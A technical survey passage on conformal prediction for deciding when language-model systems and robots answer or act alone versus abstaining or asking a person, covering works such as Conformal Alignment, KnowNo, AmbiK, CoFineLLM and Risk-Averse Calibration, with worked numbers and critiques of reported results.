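The formula suggests how to make singletons more reliable. If a system needs a 5% error rate among singletons and expects 40% of its sets to be singletons, it can use an error level of 0.40 × 5% = 2%. But a stricter level reduces the number of singletons, so the system needs a level that equals 5% times the share of singletons produced at that level.

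*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure, InfoSP, for choosing which prediction sets to report from a batch of *m* cases. The user defines which sets are informative, for example those with at most one label. InfoSP finds the largest number *k* such that at least *k* of the sets are informative at an error level of α*k*/*m*, and reports those sets. This keeps the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported sets that miss the correct label, at or below α. When few cases have informative sets, the error level becomes very strict and InfoSP may report few sets.

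#### Conformal Alignment

A language model's written answers have no fixed list of labels, so standard prediction sets are hard to apply to them. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, leave each answer as it is and decide whether to accept it. "Alignment" here means that the output meets some chosen standard, such as agreement with an expert's report. The method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted outputs that fail the standard:

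1. Collect prompts with reference answers, run the model on them and record which outputs meet the standard.
2. Use some of these examples to train a second model that predicts whether an output will meet the standard. Keep the rest for calibration.
3. For each new output, count the calibration outputs that failed the standard but have a predicted score at least as high. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of calibration outputs plus 1. The result is called a *p*-value.
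4. Sort the *m* new outputs by *p*-value. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest *p*-value is at most α*k*/*m*, and accept the first *k* outputs.

For ten new outputs and a limit of 10%, the *p*-values might be 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.31. The fifth is below its limit of 0.05, but the sixth is above its limit of 0.06, and all the later ones are also above their limits. The system therefore accepts five outputs. This works because each output has a probability of at most 0.05 of both failing the standard and having a *p*-value of 0.05 or less. Among ten outputs, the expected number of such failures is at most 0.5, which is 10% of the five accepted. The full proof also accounts for the fact that *k* depends on the data.

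The experiments used language models from 2022 and 2023. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of wrong answers among those accepted stayed within the limit on average. With a 5% limit, the method accepted about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. Gui and colleagues compared this with accepting an answer whenever the model's own estimate of being correct was at least one minus the limit, such as 95% for a 5% limit. That rule exceeded the limits and accepted fewer of the correct answers.

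Another test of the method used chest X-ray reports. A report met the standard if an automatic tool found that it matched a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. The error limit held again, and about 500 reference examples were enough for useful results. The guarantee applies to the tool's assessment, which can differ from a doctor's judgement.

#### Batches and single cases

Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, choose which cases to report and which set to report for each at the same time. When the only choices are to report one label or abstain, their method reduces to a confidence threshold. For each possible threshold, it estimates the share of errors among accepted cases as

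((1 + calibration errors above the threshold)/(*n* + 1)) / (share of new cases above the threshold),

and uses the lowest threshold for which the estimate is at most α. With 999 calibration examples, 19 errors above the threshold and half of the new cases accepted, the estimate is 0.02/0.5 = 4%. Selection with Guaranteed Risk also sets a threshold, but it bounds the risk on future inputs with high probability. This method bounds the expected share of errors in a batch.

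In simulations, the error rate among informative sets often exceeded the limit with ordinary conformal prediction, but stayed within it with the new method. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the ordinary sets happened to stay within a 10% limit, but the new method gave more correct results. Ordinary sets can therefore meet the limit without an adjustment, but they are not guaranteed to.

These guarantees become weaker when cases arrive one at a time. An unreported case counts as zero error, so for a single case, a false coverage rate of 5% means only that the probability of reporting a set and being wrong is at most 5%. A system that reports singletons 40% of the time and gets 12.5% of them wrong meets this condition exactly, because 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.05. In a batch of ten independent cases, the same system has a 99.4% chance of reporting at least one, and its false coverage rate is 12.4%. Solomon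 and colleagues offer a version for cases that arrive one by one, but for each future case it limits only the probability of reporting a set and being wrong.

Jin and Ren aim for a guarantee that holds for a case given that the system has selected it. They warn against trusting small sets without such a guarantee, and give medical diagnosis and a robot planner as examples. Their method computes a new cut-off using only the calibration examples that the system would also have selected if they had taken the new case's place. Given the selection, these examples are still exchangeable with the new case, so the rank argument works again.

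Suppose 400 of 1,000 calibration examples produce singletons, and 50 of those singletons are wrong. For a 5% error level, the new cut-off is the 381st smallest of the 400 correct labels' scores. Only 350 correct labels passed the old cut-off, so the new one is looser, and some of the singletons gain a second label. The 95% guarantee applies to these new sets, but it does not cover the second selection a system makes if it acts only on the sets that are still singletons.

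*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) points out that a system can keep its average error among selected cases at the target even when its error probability at particular times is much higher. The paper's method aims to control the error probability at each step, given the past and given that the system selected the case.

### A debate among language models

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses singletons to decide when a group of language models can answer without human help. Three models from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, discuss a multiple-choice question over four rounds. In each round, every model gives a probability for each option and sees a summary of what the others said in the previous round. The system averages the three models' probabilities and applies split conformal prediction, with a separate cut-off for each round,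 to form a prediction set. It answers as soon as the set is a singleton. If the set still has several options after the last round, the system passes them to a person. An empty set triggers a full review.

With a 5% error level, set coverage ranged from 93.0% to 97.6% across subjects and rounds, close to the 95% target. But the coverage guarantee applies only to a round chosen in advance. The system stops at the first singleton, so it has up to four chances to stop on a wrong answer. Each round's set can miss the correct answer with a probability of 5%, so the probability that at least one of the four misses it could be as high as 20%. Using an error level of 1.25% in each round would lower this limit to 5%, but would produce fewer singletons.

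The table compares this system with a common alternative that stops when all three models agree. The first five rows are subjects from MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. LogiQA tests logical reasoning and GPQA tests graduate-level science, both with four options per question. Each system's accuracy is measured only on the questions it settled before the final round, so the two accuracy columns cover different questions.

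| Questions | Share with a singleton | Accuracy of singletons | Accuracy when all models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98.2% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Physics | 87.2% | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Engineering | 52.6% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Health | 34.2% | 93.0% | 84.8% |
| Law | 6.2% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| LogiQA | 25.7% | 89.2% | 75.6% |
| GPQA | 35.2% | 91.7% | 75.3% |

Singletons were more accurate than unanimous answers in every row except mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute this to selection, because the system leaves many of the hard questions to people. The figure for law comes from only about 30 questions. In five of the eight MMLU-Pro subjects, and on LogiQA and GPQA, the share of singletons that were wrong exceeded the 5% error level. On LogiQA it was 10.8%, more than twice that level.

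Unanimity was a poor sign of correctness because the models influence each other. Of the 1,963 MMLU-Pro questions on which they disagreed at first, 23.9% ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. Including questions on which they agreed from the start, 586 of 4,158 questions ended with a wrong unanimous answer and 3,434 with a correct one. The final round's prediction set contained more than one option for 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers and 31.9% of the correct ones. These figures do not show how many errors the system prevented, because it stops at the first singleton and may have answered some of these questions in an earlier round. If a system used only the final round and referred every question with more than one option in its set to a person, the error rate among the remaining unanimous answers would fall from 14.6% to about 4%, but the person would review more than two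 correct answers for every wrong one.

A plain confidence threshold did almost as well. Requiring an average probability of at least 0.95 for the top option flagged 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and only 26.8% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that conformal prediction's advantages are its set-coverage guarantee and the shortlist it gives the reviewer. The shortlist helps more in some subjects than in others. By the final round, the average set contained 1.3 of the ten options in physics but 6.9 in law.

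## Robots that act on a single remaining plan and otherwise ask

A kitchen robot is facing a plastic bowl and a metal bowl when its user tells it to "place the bowl in the microwave". The user means the plastic one. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire, so a wrong guess would be far worse than asking a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo builds a conformal prediction set of possible plans for the robot's next step, and the robot acts without asking only if the set contains exactly one plan.

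### Four plans and "an option not listed here"

KnowNo works as follows:

1. An object detector lists what is in front of the robot. This list, the user's order and a few worked examples go into a prompt.
2. The language model writes four different plans for the next step.
3. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five.
4. The program asks the model which option is correct and records the probability that the model gives to each letter from A to E.
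5. Every option with a probability at or above a calibrated cut-off stays in the prediction set.
6. If one plan is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, the user chooses one of them or stops the robot.

For the bowl, the model might give a probability of 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal bowl, 0.07 to "not listed" and 0.08 to the two other plans together. With a cut-off of 0.20, both bowls stay in the set, and the robot asks which one to use. With a cut-off of 0.35, it would put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

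The method compares the probabilities of letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which makes it a poor way to compare plans. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of letters on orders with vague numbers, the robot asked for help in 100% of trials, up from 79%.

A prediction set can contain only plans that are among the options, so the fifth option, "an option not listed here", covers cases where the model's list lacks the right plan. If the model leaves out the plastic bowl, for example, the fifth option becomes the correct label, and a user who sees it can pick it and describe the right plan. Calibration includes such cases, so the guarantee accounts for them. But the fifth option helps only when the model gives it enough probability to be included in the prediction set. If the model leaves out a possible meaning and strongly favours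 one of its own four plans, the robot will still act without asking.

### From set coverage to task success

Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios with known correct options. Because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, they calibrated for coverage above the target, so that set coverage reaches the target with 99% probability. With 400 scenarios, a target of 85% requires calibrating for about 89%.

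If the set contains the right plan, the robot completes the task, because either that plan is the only one left or the user picks it. If the set has several plans and the right one is missing, the user stops the robot, which counts as a failure. The robot therefore fails only when the set does not contain the right plan, so its success rate is at least as high as the set's coverage.

This argument relies on four assumptions:

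- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios.
- The user always picks the right plan when the robot offers it.
- The text in the prompt correctly describes all the relevant objects.
- The robot can carry out the plan it selects.

The basic version also assumes that each scenario has exactly one correct plan. For an order such as "bring me a soda", where a Coke or a Sprite would do, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable plan to which the model gives the highest probability. The set then contains that plan at the target rate. If the Sprite falls below the cut-off, the robot can fetch a Coke without asking.

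The guarantee is marginal, so a robot with an 85% success rate could do much worse on ambiguous orders than on clear ones.

### Plans with several steps

The basic method does not extend directly to a series of decisions. Each action changes what the robot sees next, so successive steps are not exchangeable. Giving each step a separate guarantee would also let the possible errors add up, as in the four-round debate.

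KnowNo instead treats a whole task as one calibration example. The task's score depends on the lowest probability that the model gives to the correct action at any step. If the correct actions in a three-step task have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is based on 0.4. Calibrating on these minimums gives one cut-off, which the robot applies at every step.

The minimum score works because it passes the cut-off exactly when the scores of all the correct actions do. With a cut-off of 0.3, the correct actions in this example would all stay in their sets. The robot can also check each step as it arrives, without knowing the later ones.

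The guarantee holds even though a mistake could lead the robot into situations unlike those in the calibration set, where all earlier actions are assumed to be correct. As long as each prediction set contains the correct action, the robot takes it, alone or with help, and the next situation resembles those in the calibration set. Once a prediction set misses the correct action, the task counts as a failure, so later steps cannot add to the failure rate.

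Longer tasks have more chances of a low value, which lowers the cut-off and makes the prediction sets larger, so the robot asks more questions. ConformalNL2LTL later used the same minimum.

### The experiments of 2023

Ren and colleagues mostly used PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, so the success rates are now mainly of historical interest. They first tested a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. They ran 200 trials for each of three kinds of ambiguity, with a target success rate of 85%.

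| Ambiguity | Example | Trials with help | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | "receptacle" for a bowl | 18% | 1.18 |
| Numeric | "a few blocks" for two or three | 79% | 2.17 |
| Spatial | "next to" for one of four sides | 69% | 2.23 |

KnowNo's success rates were closer to the target overall than those of the other methods. One of these, Simple Set, used the same probabilities without calibration and added options until their total probability reached the target. Another had the model list the plausible options directly and succeeded on only 35% of the spatial orders.

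Two tests used real robots. In the first, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's likes and dislikes. In the second, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with drawers, bins and a microwave. To make the comparison fair, Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set until it chose the right plan as often as KnowNo in simulation.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with help |
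|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo, 75% target | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo, 85% target | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In both tests, KnowNo chose the right plan slightly more often than its target required and needed less help than Simple Set. It completed fewer kitchen tasks than the target because the robot succeeded in only about 86% of its actions, which violates the fourth assumption.

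In a kitchen test without running the robot, replacing PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 left the rate of correct plans at 87% but raised the share of trials that needed help to 86%. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options labelled D and E, regardless of their content. Calibration compensated by producing larger prediction sets, so the user had to answer more questions.

### How often the robot was wrong when it acted alone

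The 87% success rate includes trials in which the user chose the plan, so it does not measure how often the robot was right when it acted without help. In every 100 kitchen trials, 13 ended without the right plan, and the robot acted without help in 33. By the earlier bound on singleton errors, the robot was wrong in at most 13 of those 33 trials, or 39%.

This is a loose bound rather than a measured error rate, because Ren and colleagues do not report how many of the failures happened when the robot acted alone. It is still worrying. When the robot never asked for help, the model's first choice was wrong in 38% of trials. The published totals are therefore compatible with the robot being no more reliable when it chose to act alone than when it never asked.

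Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) report the closest published figure in *Introspective Planning*. They rebuilt the kitchen tasks and measured an "overstep rate", which they define in one place as the share of decisions made without help that are wrong. KnowNo's rate was 37.5% with GPT-4 (about 21 of 56 decisions) and 58.8% with GPT-3.5 (about 30 of 51).

These figures probably overstate the error rate, because Liang and colleagues also describe the measure as covering "over-confident" choices. Their results for another method, Auto-CoT, support this reading. Auto-CoT succeeded on 97% of tasks and acted alone on 28%, so at most 11% of its unaided decisions can have failed. Its overstep rate, however, was 19.3%. The measure seems to include ambiguous orders that the robot guessed correctly. Neither group reports what share of KnowNo's unaided plans were wrong.

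### Explaining the options before choosing

Liang and colleagues also criticise success rates and help rates as measures of question quality. If a user asks for a soda and the set contains a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the trial can count as a success although the question is partly irrelevant. A low help rate is not necessarily good, since a robot should ask when an order is ambiguous.

Introspective planning adds a reasoning step. People mark the valid options for 400 example tasks, and the model writes out why those options are valid. When a new order arrives, the program retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model uses them to explain its new options before it chooses. The model can then list the valid options directly, or the program can apply conformal prediction to the model's probabilities.

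The table shows results with GPT-4 on 200 kitchen tasks. The conformal methods had a target of 85%. "Exact sets" is the share of sets that contained all the valid options and nothing else.

| Method | Success | Asked for help | Asked on clear tasks | Overstep rate | Exact sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 83.0% | 72.0% | 47.6% | 37.5% | 37.0% |
| Introspective, conformal | 83.0% | 60.5% | 3.2% | 25.3% | 53.5% |
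| Introspective, direct | 99.5% | 68.5% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 94.5% |

KnowNo asked about nearly half of the clear orders, so a question from the robot was a poor sign that the order was ambiguous. The explanations removed most of these questions.

The direct version did best on almost every measure, although it has no guarantee. Part of the difference comes from the 85% target, which allows the conformal cut-off to exclude the right plan in up to 15% of cases even when the model is good enough to do better.

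Liang and colleagues also tested orders with a safety risk, like the one about the bowls. On a collection of ordinary and risky tasks, KnowNo acted on an unsafe plan without asking in only 1% of cases. But on the safety-critical tasks alone, 64% of its prediction sets included a potentially unsafe option. The robot relied on the user to reject the metal bowl, so the assumption that users help faithfully matters a great deal in such cases.

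Ambiguous orders pose a further difficulty because KnowNo's five probabilities add up to 1, so two equally valid plans have to share the total. Liang and colleagues tried a version that evaluates whole groups of options, such as "both bowls are valid and nothing else is", and guarantees that the correct group is among those it keeps, but the results were too conservative to be useful.

### Teams of robots

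The number of joint plans grows quickly with the number of robots. Four robots with ten possible actions each have 10,000 joint actions at every step. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) avoid scoring every combination by letting the robots choose in turn. Each robot sees the choices already made and forms a prediction set for its own action, so the program scores only 40 options per step. Calibration uses the lowest probability of a correct action across all robots and steps, which extends KnowNo's guarantee to the whole mission. Because each robot has its own set, the user can also see which one needs help.

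When a robot's prediction set does not contain exactly one option, the team tries again in a different order and asks a person for help only after a fixed number of attempts. In the experiments, the team needed less human help than a version of KnowNo that treated all the robots as one, especially when teams were large.

The second attempts are a weak point in the guarantee. Wang, He and Kantaros argue that changing the order is harmless because the calibration missions also use varying orders. But the team keeps an order because it produced singletons, and nobody chose the calibration orders that way. Like the debating language models, the team has several chances to settle on a wrong singleton. The guarantee is better supported if the robots ask a person without first trying another order.

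### A benchmark of paired kitchen orders

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, tested KnowNo on more varied orders. Their benchmark has 1,000 pairs, each with a clear order and an ambiguous version of it. For example, one order asks for coffee in "a ceramic mug", and its partner asks for coffee in "a mug" when the kitchen also has a glass one. The ambiguities involve personal preferences, common sense or safety. Ivanova and colleagues expect a good robot to ask about preferences but usually to resolve the other two kinds itself.

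KnowNo was calibrated on 100 orders with a target of 80% and tested on 800. Each order has keywords for the intended action, such as "ceramic", and the last two columns show the share of these keywords that appeared in the prediction sets.

| Model | Asked: clear | Asked: preferences | Keywords: clear | Keywords: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
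| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 56% | 32% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 36% | 17% |

With the two GPT models, the robot never asked for help. With the Llama models, it asked about half the time, whether or not the order was ambiguous. Two other conformal methods were no better at distinguishing ambiguous orders from clear ones. With LAP, which also accounts for whether an action is possible and safe, the robot never asked when using either GPT model. With LofreeCP, which measures uncertainty from repeated answers, the robot using GPT-4 asked for help on 22% of clear orders and 18% of preferences.

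Ivanova and colleagues blame overconfidence, because the GPT models give almost all the probability to one option, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If a model is often confident and wrong, calibration should lower the cut-off until the robot asks more, as it did with GPT-3.5 in Ren and colleagues' kitchen experiments. Although the keyword score is not a success rate, a score of 9% on clear orders is hard to reconcile with an 80% target.

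Two differences from the original set-up may have contributed. First, the published prompts offer only four plans, without "an option not listed here". If none of the four is right, no cut-off can put the right plan in the set. Second, for preferences, any plausible object counted as correct in calibration, but the keyword score accepted only the one the user wanted. A set containing only the glass mug could therefore be correct in calibration and wrong in the test. This could explain why the robot did not ask about mugs, but not why it did so badly on clear orders.

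When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo on its original kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5, it succeeded in 79% of cases and asked in 85%, close to the earlier results. The failure on AmbiK therefore suggests that the method does not transfer easily to new tasks and labels. It does not contradict the theorem, which covers only the options and the definition of "correct" that the designer used in calibration.

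### Training a model to need less help

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) try to reduce the number of questions by training the language model for use with conformal prediction. Ordinary training rewards a high probability for the correct action. CoFineLLM adds a penalty when the correct action and a wrong one both pass the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives the correct action a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3, the penalty is roughly proportional to 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The penalty nearly disappears when the correct action falls well below the cut-off, so training concentrates on accuracy first. CoFineLLM recalculates the cut-off regularly as the model changes.

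The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to move a simulated agent around a grid and pick up or place coloured objects. The model chose among six actions, such as "turn left" and "pick up". The table shows results for a 95% target on 400 new missions. "New objects" refers to 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, for which they kept the old calibration.

| Missions | Training | Steps with help | Missions completed correctly | Missions without help |
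|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | Ordinary | 12.7% | 98.7% | 41.2% |
| | CoFineLLM | 9.7% | 98.7% | 49.8% |
| New objects | Ordinary | 11.7% | 95.1% | 58.9% |
| | CoFineLLM | 6.0% | 98.1% | 71.7% |

Ordinary training brought most of the improvement, and the conformal penalty added less. These figures also bound unaided errors much more tightly than the kitchen experiment did. On familiar missions, CoFineLLM failed 1.3% of the time and finished 49.8% of missions without help, so at most 2.6% of the unaided missions failed.

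But an order such as "pick up the yellow ball" is not ambiguous. The model was unsure how to reach the ball, and training made it better at that. With the microwave order, the penalty would apply equally to a set that rightly contained both bowls, and could teach the model to favour whichever bowl was more often correct in the training data. The experiments do not test this. More recent work also covers other tasks. *ENCP* (2026) is a conformal method for vision-and-language navigation, in which an agent follows written directions using what it sees.

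### Orders with an answer chosen in advance

In their simulated tests, Ren and colleagues chose the goal first and then made the instruction vague. "Put two blocks in the blue bowl" could become "put a few blocks in the blue bowl", and the correct number was still two. Each calibration scenario therefore had a known answer. For a robot in a real home, they suggest that users could reveal their true intentions while the robot collects calibration data. In the experiments, labelling took about 1.5 hours for single-step scenarios and about 4 hours for 400 multi-step ones.

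KnowNo compares plans for the next step without listing interpretations of the goal, so the robot does not need to ask when two meanings lead to the same plan, just as in an agreement region. The plans are short and concrete, so a user can easily recognise the right one. The experiments do not show whether people could choose as reliably between long plans whose consequences are hard to foresee.

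The food-sorting task was the most similar to inferring a goal from examples. The robot saw part of a list of an imaginary person's likes and dislikes and had to sort foods missing from that part. "Likes healthy food" fits most of the full list, but the person disliked peaches and mangoes, and the part shown to the robot mentioned only the peaches. A robot that assumed the person liked healthy food would put the mango on the wrong plate. The experimenters could count this as an error because they had written the full list.

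Even with a fixed answer, a prediction set can contain a single plan when the order has several plausible meanings. In one kitchen scenario, the user said "Put the soda in the drawer" with two sodas on the counter and two drawers below it. KnowNo's set contained only the plan to put the Coke in the top drawer. The user wanted this, but Ren and colleagues attribute the singleton to the model's bias towards top drawers. Under El-Yaniv and Wiener's agreement rule, the robot would have abstained if the other soda or drawer was still a possible meaning. For the similar order "Put the Coke in the drawer", the experimenters picked the intended drawer at random, so a robot that acts without asking will choose the wrong one half the time.

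## Choosing the action with the best worst case over a prediction set

A robot that acts only on singletons has to ask whenever two labels remain, which can be too strict because one action may be acceptable under both. Suppose the prediction set for the open notebook again contains "leave" and "put away". The robot could also close the notebook and stack it at the edge of the desk, which would be tolerable in both cases, though not the owner's first choice in either. The utilities in the table are invented.

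| Action | Owner wants it left | Owner wants it put away | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Put it away | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Close it and stack it | 6 | 7 | **6** |

The max-min rule picks the action with the highest worst-case utility over the prediction set. Here, that action is stacking. Asking can be a fourth action. If asking has a utility of 5 whatever the answer, the robot still stacks the notebook, but if it has a utility of 8, the robot asks.

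When one action is best under every label in the set, no other action can have a better worst case, so the max-min rule selects that action. The rule can also select an action when the labels disagree about which is best, but applying it then requires knowing how much worse a second-best action is.

### A utility level that holds in most cases

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, show what kind of agent should use this rule. For each input *x*, their agent picks an action *a*(*x*) and states a utility level ν(*x*), called a certificate. If *u*(*a*, *y*) is the utility of action *a* when the correct label is *y*, the certificates must satisfy

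P(*u*(*a*(*X*), *Y*) ≥ ν(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α.

Within this limit, the agent maximizes the average certificate. With α = 0.1, the utility may fall below the certificate in up to 10% of cases, and how far it falls does not affect the agent's objective.

Prediction sets with 90% set coverage provide such certificates. The agent takes the max-min action and states its worst-case utility, which is 6 for the notebook. The actual utility is at least this high whenever the set contains the correct label, which happens in at least 90% of cases.

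Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for any α below 0.5, no other rule for choosing actions from the same sets has a better worst-case guarantee. Suppose another rule leaves the notebook where it is. Every object could be like this notebook, and the owner could always want it put away. The set-coverage guarantee would still hold, because the correct label would always be in the set. The other rule could then certify only 0, while the max-min rule would certify 6.

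Even an agent that knows the exact probability of every label loses nothing by working from well-designed prediction sets. Given the best possible actions and certificates, the set for each input can be defined as every label under which the chosen action reaches its certificate. The correct label is in the set exactly when the certificate holds, so the set contains it with probability at least 1 − α. The max-min action over this set has a worst case at least as good as the certificate. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a short proof for a single input with known probabilities. In econometrics, *Certified Decisions* (2025) develops similar guarantees by optimising against a confidence set.

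### The singleton rule as a special case

Simeone notes that abstaining can count as another action. Suppose a system can answer with any label or abstain. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining a value *v* between 0 and 1.

- If the set is a singleton, answering with its label has a worst case of 1, so the system answers.
- If the set has two or more labels, every answer is wrong under at least one of them and has a worst case of 0, so the system abstains.

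This is KnowNo's rule. It does not depend on the exact value of *v*, whereas Chow's rule would allow an answer only if the top probability was at least *v*.

The best sets for this utility function use the same confidence threshold as singleton-optimised conformal prediction with λ = 0. On every input, answering gains 1 − *v* over abstaining but uses up permitted errors in proportion to the chance that the answer is wrong. The agent should therefore answer the inputs with the highest top probabilities until the expected share of wrong answers reaches α, and output all the labels for the rest.

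A robot that acts only when its prediction set contains a single option behaves as if all mistakes were equally bad. With the microwave order, however, heating the plastic bowl by mistake is only a nuisance compared with heating the metal one. If that nuisance is less bad than asking a question, a robot following the max-min rule heats the plastic bowl without asking.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

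The ideal sets depend on exact probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, uses a model's estimates instead and corrects for their errors with a calibration set:

1. For an input *x* and a coverage level *t*, find the highest utility that each action reaches with probability at least *t*, according to the model. Keep the action for which this utility is highest.
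2. Choose the *t* that maximises this utility plus β*t*, where β is a reward for coverage that is the same for all inputs.
3. Form a prediction set from all labels under which the chosen action reaches that utility.
4. Find the smallest β for which the sets contain the correct label in at least a share 1 − α of cases, counting the calibration examples and the new input. The new input's label is unknown, so try each candidate label in turn and keep those that end up in their own sets.
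5. Take the max-min action over the final set.

As in ordinary conformal prediction, the set-coverage guarantee requires exchangeability but not an accurate model. A better model leads to higher certificates.

The main experiment used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses. An image-recognition network estimated their probabilities, and the agent chose among four actions with these utilities:

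| Correct diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the network gives a patient a 60% chance of being normal, 25% of pneumonia, 10% of COVID-19 and 5% of lung opacity. Taking no action gives a utility of 10 with probability 0.6. For any higher coverage level, testing is best because its utility is at least 4 whatever the diagnosis. The algorithm therefore compares 10 + 0.6β with 4 + β. If β is below 15, the set is {normal} and the patient gets no action. If β is above 15, the set contains all four diagnoses and the patient gets more tests.

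### Results on X-rays and films

Kiyani and colleagues compared their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, with an agent that calibrates the same network and takes the action with the highest expected utility. That agent had the highest average utility, but it took no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. With a 2% error level, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this to under 10% while lowering average utility by less than 5%. It also had a higher average utility than the max-min rule applied to prediction sets from three other conformal methods.

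With these utilities, testing has the best worst case for every set of two or more diagnoses. The max-min rule is therefore a singleton rule again, with testing in place of abstaining, and the improvement over the other conformal methods comes entirely from the sets. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, repeated the experiment with a 5% error level. Sets from Risk-Averse Calibration contained 3.25 diagnoses on average, compared with 2.47 for an ordinary conformal score. Yet it ordered tests for only 68% of patients, compared with 95%. Reducing a set from four diagnoses to two is no help if the patient needs more tests either way. (The published figures do not quite fit together. Only the set {normal} leads to no action, which 31% of patients received, so the average should be at most 3.05.)

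The second experiment used the MovieLens collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film had a utility of its rating minus 3, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. Here the max-min rule does act on some sets with more than one rating. For example, it recommends a film whose set is {4, 5}. Compared with maximising expected utility, Risk-Averse Calibration with a 5% error level made 75% fewer recommendations of films that the user rated 1 or 2, but its average utility was 15% lower.

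### Different error rates for different actions

The certificates are marginal, so they can fail much more often for some actions than for others, just as misses can be concentrated among singletons. If every patient sent for testing had a set with all four diagnoses and the overall miss rate were 5%, all the misses would be among the other 32% of patients, and about 16% of their sets would be wrong.

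Zhu and colleagues found that set coverage was 95.3% overall but only 87.1% in the cases where Risk-Averse Calibration took one particular action. Their own method calibrates a separate β for each action, aiming to guarantee coverage among the cases where the agent takes that action. It raised the 87.1% coverage to 92.7%, still short of 95%, and reduced the critical error rate from 3.99% to 0.35%. Zhu and colleagues stress that the average set grew only slightly, from 3.25 to 3.37 diagnoses, but the share of patients sent for more tests rose from 68% to 91%.

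### Maximising expected utility

Calibrated probabilities are better than a prediction set for maximizing average utility. Suppose the probability is 0.85 that the owner wants the notebook left and 0.15 that they want it put away. Both labels pass the earlier cut-off of 0.12 for 95% set coverage, so the max-min rule stacks the notebook. Stacking has an expected utility of 6.15, compared with 8.5 for leaving it. The prediction set does not show which label is more likely, so an agent that has only the set cannot compare these expected utilities.

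Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that prediction sets don't come with a procedure for doctors and other experts to choose an action. With calibrated probabilities and no information beyond what the model has, an expert can take the action with the highest expected utility. With a set, a doctor might check a diagnosis she already has in mind, treat all the labels in the set as equally likely, or combine the set with her own expectations. For example, she might think that three conditions have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 before seeing a 95% set that contains only the last two. If she applies the 95% to this patient, she will revise the probabilities to 5%, 63% and 32%, although the guarantee is only an average over patients.

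Hullman and colleagues accept that the max-min rule may be reasonable for some medical decisions, but they question fixing set coverage first and then maximising utility, since a decision maker may care more about a minimum utility or about small sets.

Fully calibrated probabilities are hard to obtain because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of labels. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) show that a weaker property, decision calibration, can be enough. Roughly, it requires that among the cases where the forecasts favour a given action, the average forecast matches the actual label frequencies. Even an agent that prepares for the worst distribution consistent with this property should then act as if the forecasts were correct.

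#### Rare but very costly errors

In the X-ray experiment's utility table, taking no action instead of testing loses 8 points if the patient has COVID-19 and gains 6 if the patient is healthy. If these are the only two possibilities, no action is the better choice once the probability of being healthy exceeds 57%. If that threshold seems too low, the problem is in the utilities, so the many untreated COVID-19 patients are not evidence that maximising expected utility is reckless.

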